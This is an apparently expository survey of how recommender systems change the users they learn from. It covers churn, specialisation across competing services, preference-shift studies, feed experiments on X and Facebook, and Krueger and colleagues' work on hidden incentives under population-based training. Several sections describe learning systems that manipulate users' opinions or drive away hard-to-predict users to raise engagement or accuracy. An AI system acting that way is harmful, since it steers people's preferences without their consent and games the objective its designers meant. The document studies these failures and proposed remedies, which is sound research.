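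Shashidhar and colleagues also analysed about 410 million interactions from a commercial music service. They counted listeners as lost after 30 days without activity. Close to half of those who mostly played niche music left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. This large difference does not show that poor recommendations made niche listeners leave, because they may, for example, be more willing to try other services. In a simulation using the researchers' model, fitted to these data, niche users dropped out as predicted. However, the model assumes that users leave in response to bad recommendations, so the simulation does not test whether they do.

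### When users can choose another service

People who leave one service may join a rival that also retrains its model. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies groups that gradually move their time to whichever services have lower losses for them, while each service refits its model to its current users. Because participation moves between services, total participation does not shrink.

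Suppose two services each have the same 60–40 mix of users and both offer content at 0.4. Neither group has a reason to switch. But if one service happens to gain a few users who want 0, its next value is slightly lower, which attracts more of them, while the other service's value rises. Eventually one service offers 0 to the 60% who want 0, the other offers 1 to the 40% who want 1, and the error is zero for every user.

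Dean and colleagues prove that this is typical. If losses are convex and everyone keeps reducing their own loss under current conditions, the total loss never rises. In almost every stable outcome, each group uses only one service. The exception is a group split between services that are all as good for it as possible, and a small change in the group's needs would upset that split. Specialisation therefore emerges when groups need different models, even if no company plans it. They saw the same pattern in a simulation, using 2018 census data from California, of three services that predicted commuting times for six racial groups.

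The process resembles k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning data points to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. Like k-means, it can settle on a poor arrangement. Suppose 45% of people want 0, 45% want 1 and 10% want 5. If the first two groups share a service at 0.5 and the third has its own, the average squared error is 0.225. If instead the first group has its own service at 0 and the other two share one at about 1.73, the average squared error is 1.31, but nobody moves because everyone prefers their current service.

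Having more services generally helps, but not everyone benefits. Dean and colleagues started a simulation with two services and fifty groups, and repeatedly split a service in two until there was one for each group. The total loss fell, but some groups were worse off at some intermediate stages.

Services can converge even when users are not perfectly rational. Su and Dean (2024), in *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose*, assume that people arrive one at a time and sometimes pick a service at random. Each service updates its model slightly, and only when a user chooses that service. The services still converge to a point where small changes to their models would not reduce users' overall loss.

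A specialised service may suit its own users and still be bad for everyone else. The service at 0 has an error of 1 for each of the forty people who went elsewhere, but its log doesn't record these errors. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, call this the overspecialisation trap. They assume people sometimes choose by loyalty and otherwise by quality. If people choose by loyalty at least half the time, a service can end up with an arbitrarily high loss on the whole population, even though a model that works well for everyone exists.

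This is an exposure loop in which the missing data are about people instead of items. A service can fill some home page slots at random to learn whether visitors like an unfamiliar film, but this doesn't reach people who never open the page. Narang and colleagues suggest that the service could learn about those people by querying rivals' models, for instance through an account on a competing site, and training partly on the answers.

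They tested this with five simulated services and real data. On MovieLens ratings, the mean squared error of the service that queried its rivals fell from about 6.2 to 3.5. If the errors are in squared stars, the improved model was still typically off by almost two stars. On a census task, predicting who had a job, accuracy rose from about 60% to 78%, and around fifty queries produced most of the gain. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to assign people to preferred services, and in the main experiments the querying service knew which rival each person preferred. The gain persisted when some queries went to the wrong rival.

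### Why a population is a difficult environment to learn from

Reinforcement-learning researchers often train an agent in a simulator such as a game, which they can restart from the same position after a loss. A service can't bring back the users it has driven away to try a different model on them, so exploration can do lasting harm. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a music service that plays a new listener a song from an unconventional genre. The reaction would reveal a good deal about the listener's taste, but someone who dislikes the song may leave before the service can use that information.

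Engineers can first train a system on simulated users, but the result depends on how they assume people will respond. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) compares two reinforcement-learning agents after 1,000 training episodes each. One trains on a fixed population, and the other on a population that reacts to its decisions, with the reaction included in its gradient. The paper then tests both on the same simulated populations. The first agent shows that even a standard policy-gradient method can fail to account for an agent's effect on the population if its designers leave that effect out of training.

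Analysts also can't run two policies on the same people from the same starting point, which would be the ideal way to measure what a policy caused. Companies usually compare random groups of users instead, but the groups can affect each other. Suppose the service in the first example offered 0.3 to half of its users and 0.4 to the rest, then retrained one model on everyone who stayed. The test could measure who left in the first round. After that, both halves would receive content from the shared model, so the test would not show where either policy would have led on its own.

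*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports a four-week test of recommendations designed to reduce departures from the job-matching site Wantedly Visit. The new method moved people at risk of leaving up the rankings, with a smaller boost for those who already appeared often in recruiters' lists. Some users were exposed to both the old and the new method, which complicated the comparison, so the researchers also analyzed about 12,600 users who had encountered only one. This removes the direct overlap, but those users may be less visible than average. Places near the top of a list are also limited, so moving one candidate up can still push another down.

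Much of the state is also hidden. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that a service knows neither which group a user belongs to nor how many groups exist. Even departure is hard to observe. If a service counts users as gone after 30 days of inactivity, it counts someone on a five-week trip as gone and someone who decided yesterday never to return as active. A learning system may therefore treat two different populations as the same state. If everyone in the first example wanted content at 0 or 1 but the service recorded only its average error, it could not tell whether sixty users wanted 0 and forty wanted 1, or the reverse. Yet the better choice for the first population is worse for the second.

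When users respond slowly, the system is easier to analyze mathematically, but its effects on them are harder to measure. Shashidhar and colleagues assume that users tolerate some bad recommendations, so the model adapts much faster than they do. This lets the researchers treat the population as nearly fixed while the model settles. But by the time someone leaves, the service may have retrained many times, and it is unclear which version was responsible. Early results can also be misleading. In one of the researchers' simulations, both groups initially became more likely to visit, with the popular group's rate rising from 0.50 to 0.60 and the niche group's from 0.50 to 0.51. An experiment that ended at that point would have shown a benefit for both groups, but the niche group's rate then began to fall, and eventually the whole group left.

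People may also choose services strategically. Shekhtman and Dean (2024), in *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting*, consider borrowers who apply only to lenders likely to approve them. Suppose a lender tightens its rule and the people who would default stop applying. Its newest data then contain no defaults, so retraining on those data alone may relax the rule and bring those people back. They show that this cycle can continue indefinitely. If lenders also train on older data, the process converges under certain conditions, including that some model could classify everyone correctly. Lenders then make no errors on the people who apply, and those who would default leave the system. These departures benefit the lenders, so losing a user isn't always a sign of failure.

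Finally, other companies and outside events affect the same population. Dean and colleagues mention that world events can create interest in new topics. A rival's retraining can also draw users away from a service whose own model has not changed. The same action by a learning system may therefore have a different result next month. Running a randomized comparison over the same period can help an analyst, because a news event or a rival's launch affects both groups. The measured effect may still depend on which alternatives were available. A weak recommendation may drive away few users when the service has no close competitor, and many more once a good one opens.

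## Recommenders that change what users want

A service's training data can change even if every user stays, because the same people may come to want different things. Jiang and colleagues built this kind of shift into their simulation, and the MovieLens log was too coarse to show whether one had occurred. If recommendations cause preference shifts, the service faces a full reinforcement-learning problem. It exploits the shifts, however, only if its algorithm picks items partly for their effect on what users will want later.

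### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that a long-horizon recommender can learn to manipulate users' opinions if doing so makes the users easier to engage. They draw a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which. One path runs from a recommendation to recorded clicks and then to the reward, as designers intend. Another runs from a recommendation to the user's hidden interests, then to later clicks and the reward. User tampering is "learnable" if the system could raise its expected reward by changing those interests.

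Suppose a user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Each right-wing article annoys her and raises her click rate on left-wing articles by five percentage points, up to a maximum of 75%. (The five-point figure is invented.) Over 30 recommendations, a system that shows her only left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. A system that shows seven right-wing articles and then 23 left-wing ones would get about 18. The first right-wing article lowers expected clicks by 0.3 immediately and adds 0.05 for every later left-wing article, so it increases the total only if more than six of those follow. A myopic system, which maximizes only immediate clicks, would show her only left-wing articles.

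Kasirzadeh and Evans tested a similar case with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. In each session, it recommended 30 political articles in a row to one of five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. As in the example, articles from the opposing side made users more partisan. For the four users with a political leaning, the learned policy used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify which side they were on. It then showed them mostly opposing articles for another quarter, and mostly articles they agreed with for the rest. The centrist got articles that matched their initial preferences. The policy Q-learning produced followed the same pattern with four partisan users not included in training.

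The main objection is that Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising response into the simulation. With enough training, Q-learning will find any strategy that increases reward in a small environment, so the result shows that an algorithm can discover such a strategy, but not that one would work on real users. The researchers cite studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, but acknowledge that their environment is highly abstracted.

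They also report that a much cruder policy, which recommended at random for ten steps and then kept to whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. They find it worrying that training still converged on tampering. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because about three of the ten random articles would come from the opposing side, so the cruder policy also polarises users, though by accident.

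Kasirzadeh and Evans test whether a reinforcement-learning recommender "exploits" tampering by comparing the policy it learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences. If the two differ in any state, the algorithm exploits tampering. This definition would cover too much if we applied it to the film service. If nightly documentaries made Ana fonder of documentaries, Sunday's retraining would raise her predicted ratings for them and the service would rank them higher. If her tastes were fixed, it would not. The two policies would therefore differ, even though the service never chose a film for its effect on her. So the test can detect that a preference shift influenced training, but not whether the algorithm planned for one.

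### Predicting preference shifts before deployment

A more direct way to isolate planning is to compare a myopic recommender with a long-horizon one on the same users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues made this comparison in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), as part of a larger proposal. They want companies to use only logs from earlier recommenders to estimate how a new one would change people before it is deployed.

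Their method trains a neural network on records of what each user saw and chose. The network takes a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over her current preferences, which nobody observes. A separate formula, the choice model, converts preferences into choices. It assumes that the probability of choosing an item x is proportional to

(share of x on the page) × e^(β x·u)

where u is the user's preference vector, x·u is the engagement she gets from the item, and β sets how consistently she picks what she likes best. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the recorded ones.

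To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it pick a page for a simulated user. They draw her choice from the model, add the page and the choice to her history, and repeat. The network then estimates the preferences she would have after each step. This works only if the network's predictions hold for histories that the old recommenders never produced, so the logs need to come from varied policies.

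Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because checking the estimates requires knowing the users' true preferences. Items and preferences are represented as directions on a circle, and engagement is highest when the two directions match. The users' preferences start at around 130°. Users choose most consistently when their preferences are near 270°, with a smaller peak in consistency at 80°, and more consistent users engage more. At each step, users tend to adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory of how people choose their own preferences.

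In a simulation of three recommenders, users' preferences remained fairly spread out under random recommendations and drifted towards 80°. The long-horizon recommender, trained by reinforcement learning, moved most users to one region around 270°. The myopic recommender moved them the same way, but less, so a horizon of one step did not prevent preference shift in this simulation.

### Judging choices by other preferences

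Ordinary engagement cannot reveal such a shift, because a user whose tastes have changed completely may be just as engaged as before. Carroll and colleagues therefore also judge her choices by the preferences she had at the start and by those she would have had after the same time with random recommendations. They treat the second set as an approximation of how her preferences would have changed naturally.

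Suppose Ana's preferences start at 130°, a recommender moves them to 270°, and she picks an item at 270°. Her current engagement is 1, the maximum. The item scores −0.77, the cosine of 140°, under her initial preferences. If random recommendations would have moved her preferences to 80°, the item scores −0.98 under those preferences. The three scores total −0.75. If her preferences had stayed at 130° and she had picked an item there, the scores would have been 1, 1 and 0.64, for a total of 2.64.

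The penalised recommenders optimise this total instead of current engagement alone. Carroll and colleagues gave the three parts equal weight and averaged the cumulative scores over 1,000 simulated users:

| Engagement judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
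| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the longer horizon raised current engagement by 31% but lowered the total by 35%. The long-horizon recommender had the best total of all once the penalty was added.

Engagement fell by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, and the penalised long-horizon recommender engaged users less than the plain myopic one. A company that cares mainly about engagement would have little reason to adopt it. Its choices also suited users' initial preferences better than their current ones (6.21 against 5.28), so someone who had outgrown an interest would apparently keep getting recommendations for it. The researchers say they included the random standard because they do not want to keep people's preferences static. But random recommendations are not neutral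 either, since in a catalogue full of action films they would mostly expose people to action films.

The results so far came from training and scoring recommenders on the true simulated users. A real company would have only the learned model of its users, so the researchers also trained long-horizon recommenders on that model. The penalised version scored 15.52 under the users' true preferences, and the unpenalised one scored 3.36. The learned model estimated these scores at 15.15 and 7.17, so it ranked the two correctly but more than doubled the unpenalised recommender's score. It also predicted that users whose preferences had developed under random recommendations would like the unpenalised recommender's choices (1.48), when they would have disliked them (−1.83). An auditor could perhaps use such a model to compare two recommenders, but could not use it to certify that a recommender is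 harmless.

All these numbers come from simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the long-horizon system would act on its incentive. The method also depends on the choice model. Its estimates remained good when that model was moderately wrong, but larger errors made them worse. With real people, researchers could check only the predicted choices, and different preferences can lead to the same choices. The experiment still shows that a preference shift, an incentive to cause it and an algorithm that acts on the incentive can occur together. How often they do in practice depends on how people respond to what they see.

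### How the assumed psychology alters the result

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), Curmei, Haupt and colleagues criticise Carroll and colleagues for not discussing whether their theory of chosen preferences is relevant to recommender systems. Curmei and colleagues propose starting from effects that psychologists have observed, writing each as a formula, and rejecting formulas whose predictions are implausible.

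One such effect is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. If u is a user's preference vector and v the vector of the item she is shown, the formula is

uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + g(vₜ − uₜ)

so each recommendation moves her preferences a fraction g of the way towards the item. For hedonic adaptation, the tendency to return to a usual level of satisfaction, the fixed baseline b takes the place of the item:

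uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + g(b − uₜ)

These formulas have very different implications for a planner. Suppose Ana's interest is 1 in comedies and 0 in thrillers. Comedies have a strength of 1 and thrillers a strength of 2, and her rating is her interest times the strength. A myopic service shows her comedies every night and gets a rating of 1 each time. Under mere exposure with a g of 0.1, a service that shows only thrillers gets 0 on the first night, then 0.40, 0.76 and 1.08, and the ratings approach 4. After seven nights, the thriller ratings total 7.13 and the comedy ratings total 7. A service that maximizes total ratings over seven or more nights therefore does better by giving Ana a taste for thrillers.

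Under hedonic adaptation alone, with Ana's initial interests as the baseline, her rating of thrillers stays at 0 however many she sees. Recommendations then have no effect on her later preferences, so the recommender gains nothing by planning. If both effects operate and the pull towards the baseline is three times as strong as the effect of exposure, her rating approaches 1 but never exceeds it. The same algorithm with the same horizon would manipulate Ana in the first case but not in the others.

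Experiments on people do not settle which case is more realistic, because exposure increased liking in one study and reduced it in another. In a study of mere exposure that Curmei and colleagues cite, each additional exposure to a product image raised its attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to its unfamiliarity. In a study they cite for hedonic adaptation, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it.

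The effect in the song study seems closer to satiation, in which people tire of whatever they have just had. The hedonic adaptation formula doesn't fully capture this, because it doesn't depend on which item the user saw. If satiation were the main effect, a long-horizon service could gain by spacing out Ana's heist films, and she would probably like that. A system that plans around changing preferences is therefore not necessarily manipulative.

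Boredom appears in Curmei and colleagues' formula for operant conditioning, in which people come to like what exceeds their expectations and dislike what falls short. They simulated a recommender that always shows the item it predicts the user will like most. At first the user's interest in the item grows. Her expectations then catch up, one slightly disappointing experience starts a decline, and she loses almost all interest before the cycle begins again with another item. The researchers know of no such cycles in the psychological literature and suggest that their formula may be at fault. When they simulated the same recommender under mere exposure, the user's preferences moved to one item and stayed there. They did not test any of the models on data from a working service.

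They prove that preferences stay bounded in all their models, and consider unlimited interest in one kind of content implausible. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, interests could grow without limit. A researcher who finds extreme preferences in a simulation should therefore check whether the recommender produced them or the formula used to model users made them inevitable.

One of their simulated recommenders would be hard to detect with ordinary metrics. It tracks the direction in which a user's preferences are moving and recommends only items further that way. When users came to prefer what they were shown (the mere-exposure effect), it improved both engagement and the diversity of what they consumed, compared with a standard method that favours high predicted ratings but allows some variety. The diversity came from shifting the user's tastes repeatedly. When preferences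 are fixed, the standard method does better.

### Experiments on real users

Researchers have also changed what real people see and measured the results. Most of these experiments concern political opinions, which may respond differently from tastes in film. They also compare feeds or rankings rather than planning horizons, so they can show whether recommendations change people but not whether an algorithm plans to change them.

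During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results, which appeared in 2023. Users engaged less with the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

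*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that imitates YouTube. According to the University of Pennsylvania, participants watched videos for an average of 23 minutes and then answered surveys. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. The researchers had full control over the recommendations, but 23 minutes on an unfamiliar site is a small part of a person's viewing.

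A 2025 experiment, which Gauthier and colleagues describe briefly, did find that reordering people's feeds on X influenced affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one. The experiment used a browser extension to move posts with anti-democratic attitudes or partisan hostility up or down. The effect of a ranking therefore probably depends on which posts it moves.

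Gauthier and colleagues ran their own experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. They paid US users to keep either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and assigned the feeds at random. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and the rest the algorithmic one. The researchers could therefore measure both what happens when the algorithm comes on and what happens when it goes off. The effects, in standard deviations, were:

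| Outcome | Algorithm on | Algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported engagement | 0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | 0.12 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following conservative accounts | 0.17 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Following conservative activists | 0.18 | −0.01 (not significant) |

Among people who had used the chronological feed, for example, 40.9% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33.4% of those who did not switch. The effects on attitudes seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

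The difference between the two columns may explain why Meta's users did not change their views when they lost the algorithmic feed. If an algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, they keep seeing those accounts' posts after the algorithm is turned off. But the people in the first column had chosen a chronological feed before the study, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. Reweighting the groups to match on age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the difference.

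### How each change would reach the training data

The experiment on X measured changes in engagement, attitudes and followed accounts, and each would affect a retrained recommender differently.

Clicks and likes enter the log directly and become labels at the next retraining. But they are the weakest evidence of a preference shift, because people click more when a page shows them better items, even if their tastes stay the same. Posts in X's algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed, but those likes came from all users and mostly reflect which posts the algorithm selects. The experiment's engagement measure came from participants' survey answers, so it does not show what an individual clicked on.

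A user's attitude may change without affecting what the recommender logs. If someone becomes more hostile to Ukraine's president but reads and likes the same posts as before, her change of attitude will not affect the next model. If she starts to skip sympathetic reports, the next model will learn to show her fewer of them, although it has no record of her opinion. A service could therefore change people's views considerably without any sign in its data, and an auditor would need surveys to detect the change.

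Follows affect later data most directly, because they influence which posts someone sees even if the platform never retrains its model. Gauthier and colleagues examined what would have appeared in participants' chronological feeds after the seven weeks. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common for participants who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had not. The exact size of this difference is uncertain because the estimate comes from a much smaller group who had installed a browser extension.

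If a recommended post leads a user to follow its author, her feed the next day starts from a different list of accounts. The platform therefore faces a full reinforcement-learning problem rather than a bandit problem, even if her tastes haven't changed and she would always have liked that author.

### Small effects and slow loops

An effect of 0.12 standard deviations over seven weeks could be the whole effect or the beginning of a much larger one. Suppose the feed adds 0.12 in every seven-week period, and a fraction a of the existing shift carries over to the next. The shift x then follows

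xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + 0.12

The number a combines two things: how well the earlier shift persists, and how much retraining adds when the model learns from people's changed behaviour and shows them more of the same. The values of a below are invented:

| a | After 7 weeks | After 35 weeks | After about 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
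| 1.1 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 3.81 |

The trend in the last row could not continue for long in real people, because their opinions have limits. But all four rows are identical after seven weeks, so they cannot be distinguished by an experiment that ends there. Participants showed no reversal when they left the algorithmic feed, which is some evidence against very rapid fading. We can't calculate a from this result, because nobody knows how far the algorithm had already moved those people.

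A null result has the same limitation. In the X experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on attitudes was 0.04 to 0.21, which implies a standard error of about 0.04. If the true effect had been 0.03, the experiment would have found a significant result only about one time in ten. Yet 0.03 per period would add up to 0.45 over two years if nothing faded. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the YouTube paper, acknowledges practical limits to the effect sizes academic experiments can detect. The University of St.Gallen suggests in its summary of the X study that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

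Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If a feed moved half its users 0.2 to the left and half 0.2 to the right, the mean effect on their position would be zero, but a personalised model would receive different data from each half.

Even a longer experiment of this kind would also miss most of the feedback from retraining. A large platform trains its models on all its users, and a few thousand participants are a tiny share of them. A change in the participants' behaviour therefore has almost no effect on the next model, though their likes and follows can still alter their own feeds. The experiment measures how people respond to a recommender, but it leaves out nearly all of the amplification that would occur if the whole population changed together.

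To measure both, a platform could divide its users into communities with few links between them and give each its own model. It would retrain some models on their own community's data and others on equally recent data from people with chronological feeds. All the models would stay up to date, but only the first group would be trained on behaviour that their own recommendations had influenced. If preferences in the two groups of communities kept diverging over many retraining rounds, that would be good evidence of a loop. The platform would also have to survey people throughout, because it could not tell from its logs alone whether a change in behaviour came from a change in what people want or in what they see.

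## A news recommender tuned by selecting the best performers

Carroll and colleagues' myopic recommender changed its simulated users' preferences, but it never chose an item for that effect. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, however, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike argue that keeping the horizon at one step may not be enough to prevent deliberate steering. Engineers often try several models and keep whichever gets the best results. If some models do better because they have changed their users, the engineers will tend to keep those models, even if all the models are myopic.

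Krueger and colleagues use "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in a system's input data that its own outputs cause. Composition shift and preference shift both qualify when the recommender causes them. Such a shift can be the purpose of a system, since a good collision alarm prevents many of the crashes it predicts. But if a news service measures success by how accurately it predicts clicks, its score can rise because it predicts its present readers better, which is what its designers want, or because it ends up with readers who are easier to predict.

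### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

An incentive can exist without affecting what a system learns, so Krueger and colleagues distinguish four cases.

| An incentive is… | if… | Example in a news service |
|---|---|---|
| Present | the behaviour would improve performance | Some readers are hard to predict, so accuracy would rise if they left |
| Hidden | the learner would not acquire the behaviour more often than by chance, even with ample capacity and training | Training uses only the current click and ignores who comes back |
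| Revealed | the learner would acquire the behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training | An outer loop keeps the models with the highest accuracy after a month |
| Pursued | the learner actually behaves that way | The surviving models show articles that put hard-to-predict readers off |

A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because working out which articles drive readers away is too hard, or because changing readers' interests yields more reward. So if a service hasn't driven anyone away, that doesn't show that the incentive is hidden. The researchers therefore built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

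Hiding an incentive also does not prohibit the behaviour, so a recommender with no incentive to change its readers may still change them by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer such a recommender to one with an incentive to keep readers' preferences as they are, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as a convincing argument.

### Population-based training

The outer loop in most of their experiments is population-based training, an algorithm from 2017. It works as follows:

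1. Train a group of learners in parallel for a fixed number of steps, called the interval.
2. Measure how well each learner performs.
3. Replace the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. The copies include both the parameters and the settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters.
4. Change every learner's settings slightly at random, and return to step 1.

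With 20 learners, population-based training replaces four each round. It copies the parameters of successful learners to others, so any behaviour a successful learner has picked up spreads directly. Many other tuning methods choose only the settings, so they influence a model's behaviour indirectly, through the training that follows. Population-based training also selects many times during one training run.

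### A worse prediction that pays off later

In the supervised unit test, a learner predicts two numbers at every step. Both are random with a mean of zero, so predicting 0 for both is best for the current step. But if the second prediction is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step.

Suppose both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts 0 and 0 has an expected squared error of 1 on each, for a total of 2. From the second step onwards, a learner that always predicts 0 and 0.6 has an expected squared error of 1.36 on the second number and none on the first, for a total of 1.36.

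Gradient descent does not normally find this strategy, because each step reduces only the current error and leaves out the effect on later data, as retraining did in the watch-time example. Reducing the current error pulls the second prediction towards 0. Population-based training can find the strategy by selection. The training samples are random, so the learners' predictions fluctuate, and in a large group some will be above 0.5. If one of those learners has a low error at the end of the interval, the algorithm copies it over a learner with more accurate second predictions. Gradient descent then starts to pull the copy back towards 0, so the outcome depends on how often selection happens.

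Learners without an outer loop passed this test, while large groups with population-based training often failed it. The same squared error measured performance in both cases.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The other unit test resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Here the learner's opponent is its own previous action:

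| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 1/2 more reward than cooperating at the current step, but it lowers the reward at the next step by 1. A learner that always defects therefore gets −1/2 per step, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. Cooperating is better in the long run if the discount factor γ is above 1/2. The test sets γ to 0, so a properly myopic learner should defect, and one that mostly cooperates fails.

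The learners used REINFORCE, the policy-gradient algorithm mentioned earlier, to adjust a single number that set their probability of defecting. Groups had 10, 100 or 1,000 learners. The learners came to defect without an outer loop, but many learned to cooperate under population-based training, especially in large groups with short intervals between rounds of copying. A large group is more likely to contain a learner that cooperates unusually often and benefits from it, and shorter intervals create more chances to copy that learner.

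It seems odd that short intervals should help, since an interval of one step leaves no time for a later benefit. Krueger and colleagues explain this with five learners that all cooperate until learner 1 starts to defect. There is no other training, and selection follows every step. The table continues their example by the same rules:

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3–5 | Copying afterwards |
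|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects: 1/2 | Cooperates: 0 | Cooperate: 0 | 1 replaces 2 |
| 2 | Defects: −1/2 | Defects: 1/2 | Cooperate: 0 | 2 replaces 1 (no change) |
| 3 | Defects: −1/2 | Defects: −1/2 | Cooperate: 0 | 3 replaces 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates: −1 | Defects: −1/2 | Cooperate: 0 | 3 replaces 1 (no change) |
| 5 | Cooperates: 0 | Defects: −1/2 | Cooperate: 0 | 3 replaces 2 |

After the fifth step, all five cooperate again. Each defector gains once, then plays against its own defection. Because learners usually repeat their previous action, a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too. Cooperation therefore correlates with high rewards even when learners are selected on a single step's reward.

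To separate this correlation from the effect of a longer timescale, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over the interval. The learners then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step. A longer timescale by itself can therefore reveal the incentive, but it cannot explain the results with one-step intervals.

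### Q-learning without an outer loop

Correlation can also cause failures without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning with γ set to 0. Their version estimated each action's value as the average of all the rewards that had followed it, and picked actions at random 10% of the time.

If both previous actions were equally common, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. But the learner's own behaviour determines how common each one is. When it switches from cooperating to defecting, its first defection earns 1/2 and the ones that follow earn −1/2. The average for defecting can soon fall below the average for cooperating, and the learner then switches back to cooperating.

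In three of five runs, the learner cooperated 80–90% of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs that included those five, ten failed the test. Failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. They occurred only when the researchers gave the learner one artificial memory of a defection that had earned −1/2 and set the previous action to "cooperated". Without this kind of start, Q-learning always learned to defect. The result shows that a discount factor of 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it does not show that such failures are common.

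Later papers found related behaviour in games between two Q-learners. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), two players decide whether to invest in a shared pool. Keeping the money is always the better choice for each player, and the algorithm has no memory of past play, yet when the pool grows fast enough the players cooperate in cycles for much of the time. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two Q-learners can reach cooperative policies with high probability under certain conditions, including that random actions are rare enough. These results make the mechanism more credible, but they do not replicate the 2020 test because they concern two learners that adapt to each other.

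### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, in which each learner starts in its own copy of the environment and moves to a different copy after every step. A learner that cooperates still gives up 1/2, but the extra reward of 1 goes to whichever learner arrives next. Selection then favours that learner over the one that cooperated. For this to work, there should be more learners than steps in an interval, so that no learner returns to a copy before the next selection, and the copies must not influence each other.

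In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its level without an outer loop. The main exception was a group of ten learners with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to about 20% of the time. None of the Q-learning runs with swapping ended in mostly cooperative play.

### The simulated news service

The researchers then built a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step:

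1. A reader arrives. Types with higher loyalty to the service are more likely to visit.
2. The recommender predicts which type of article the reader will click, and draws one type at random from its predicted probabilities for the top position.
3. The reader clicks on an article according to the interests of her type.
4. The loyalty of her type changes by 0.03 times its interest in the top article.
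5. The type's interest in that kind of article rises by 0.003, and the simulation rescales its interests to a fixed overall size.

The change in loyalty produces composition shift, and the change in interest produces preference shift. A type's probability of visiting is proportional to e raised to the power of its loyalty. If a type has an interest of 0.5 in what it sees, 100 visits raise its loyalty by 1.5. This makes it about 4.5 times as likely to visit, relative to a type whose loyalty has not changed.

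The recommender was a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained by supervised learning to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using the same random seeds. Each trial had 20 learners, which all started with the same readers. Population-based training compared the learners' accuracy every 10 steps and copied parameters from the best to the worst. It did not adjust any settings.

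Selection made the predictions improve faster and reach higher accuracy. Both the mix of readers and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The service typically ended up with a single type of reader after a few hundred steps.

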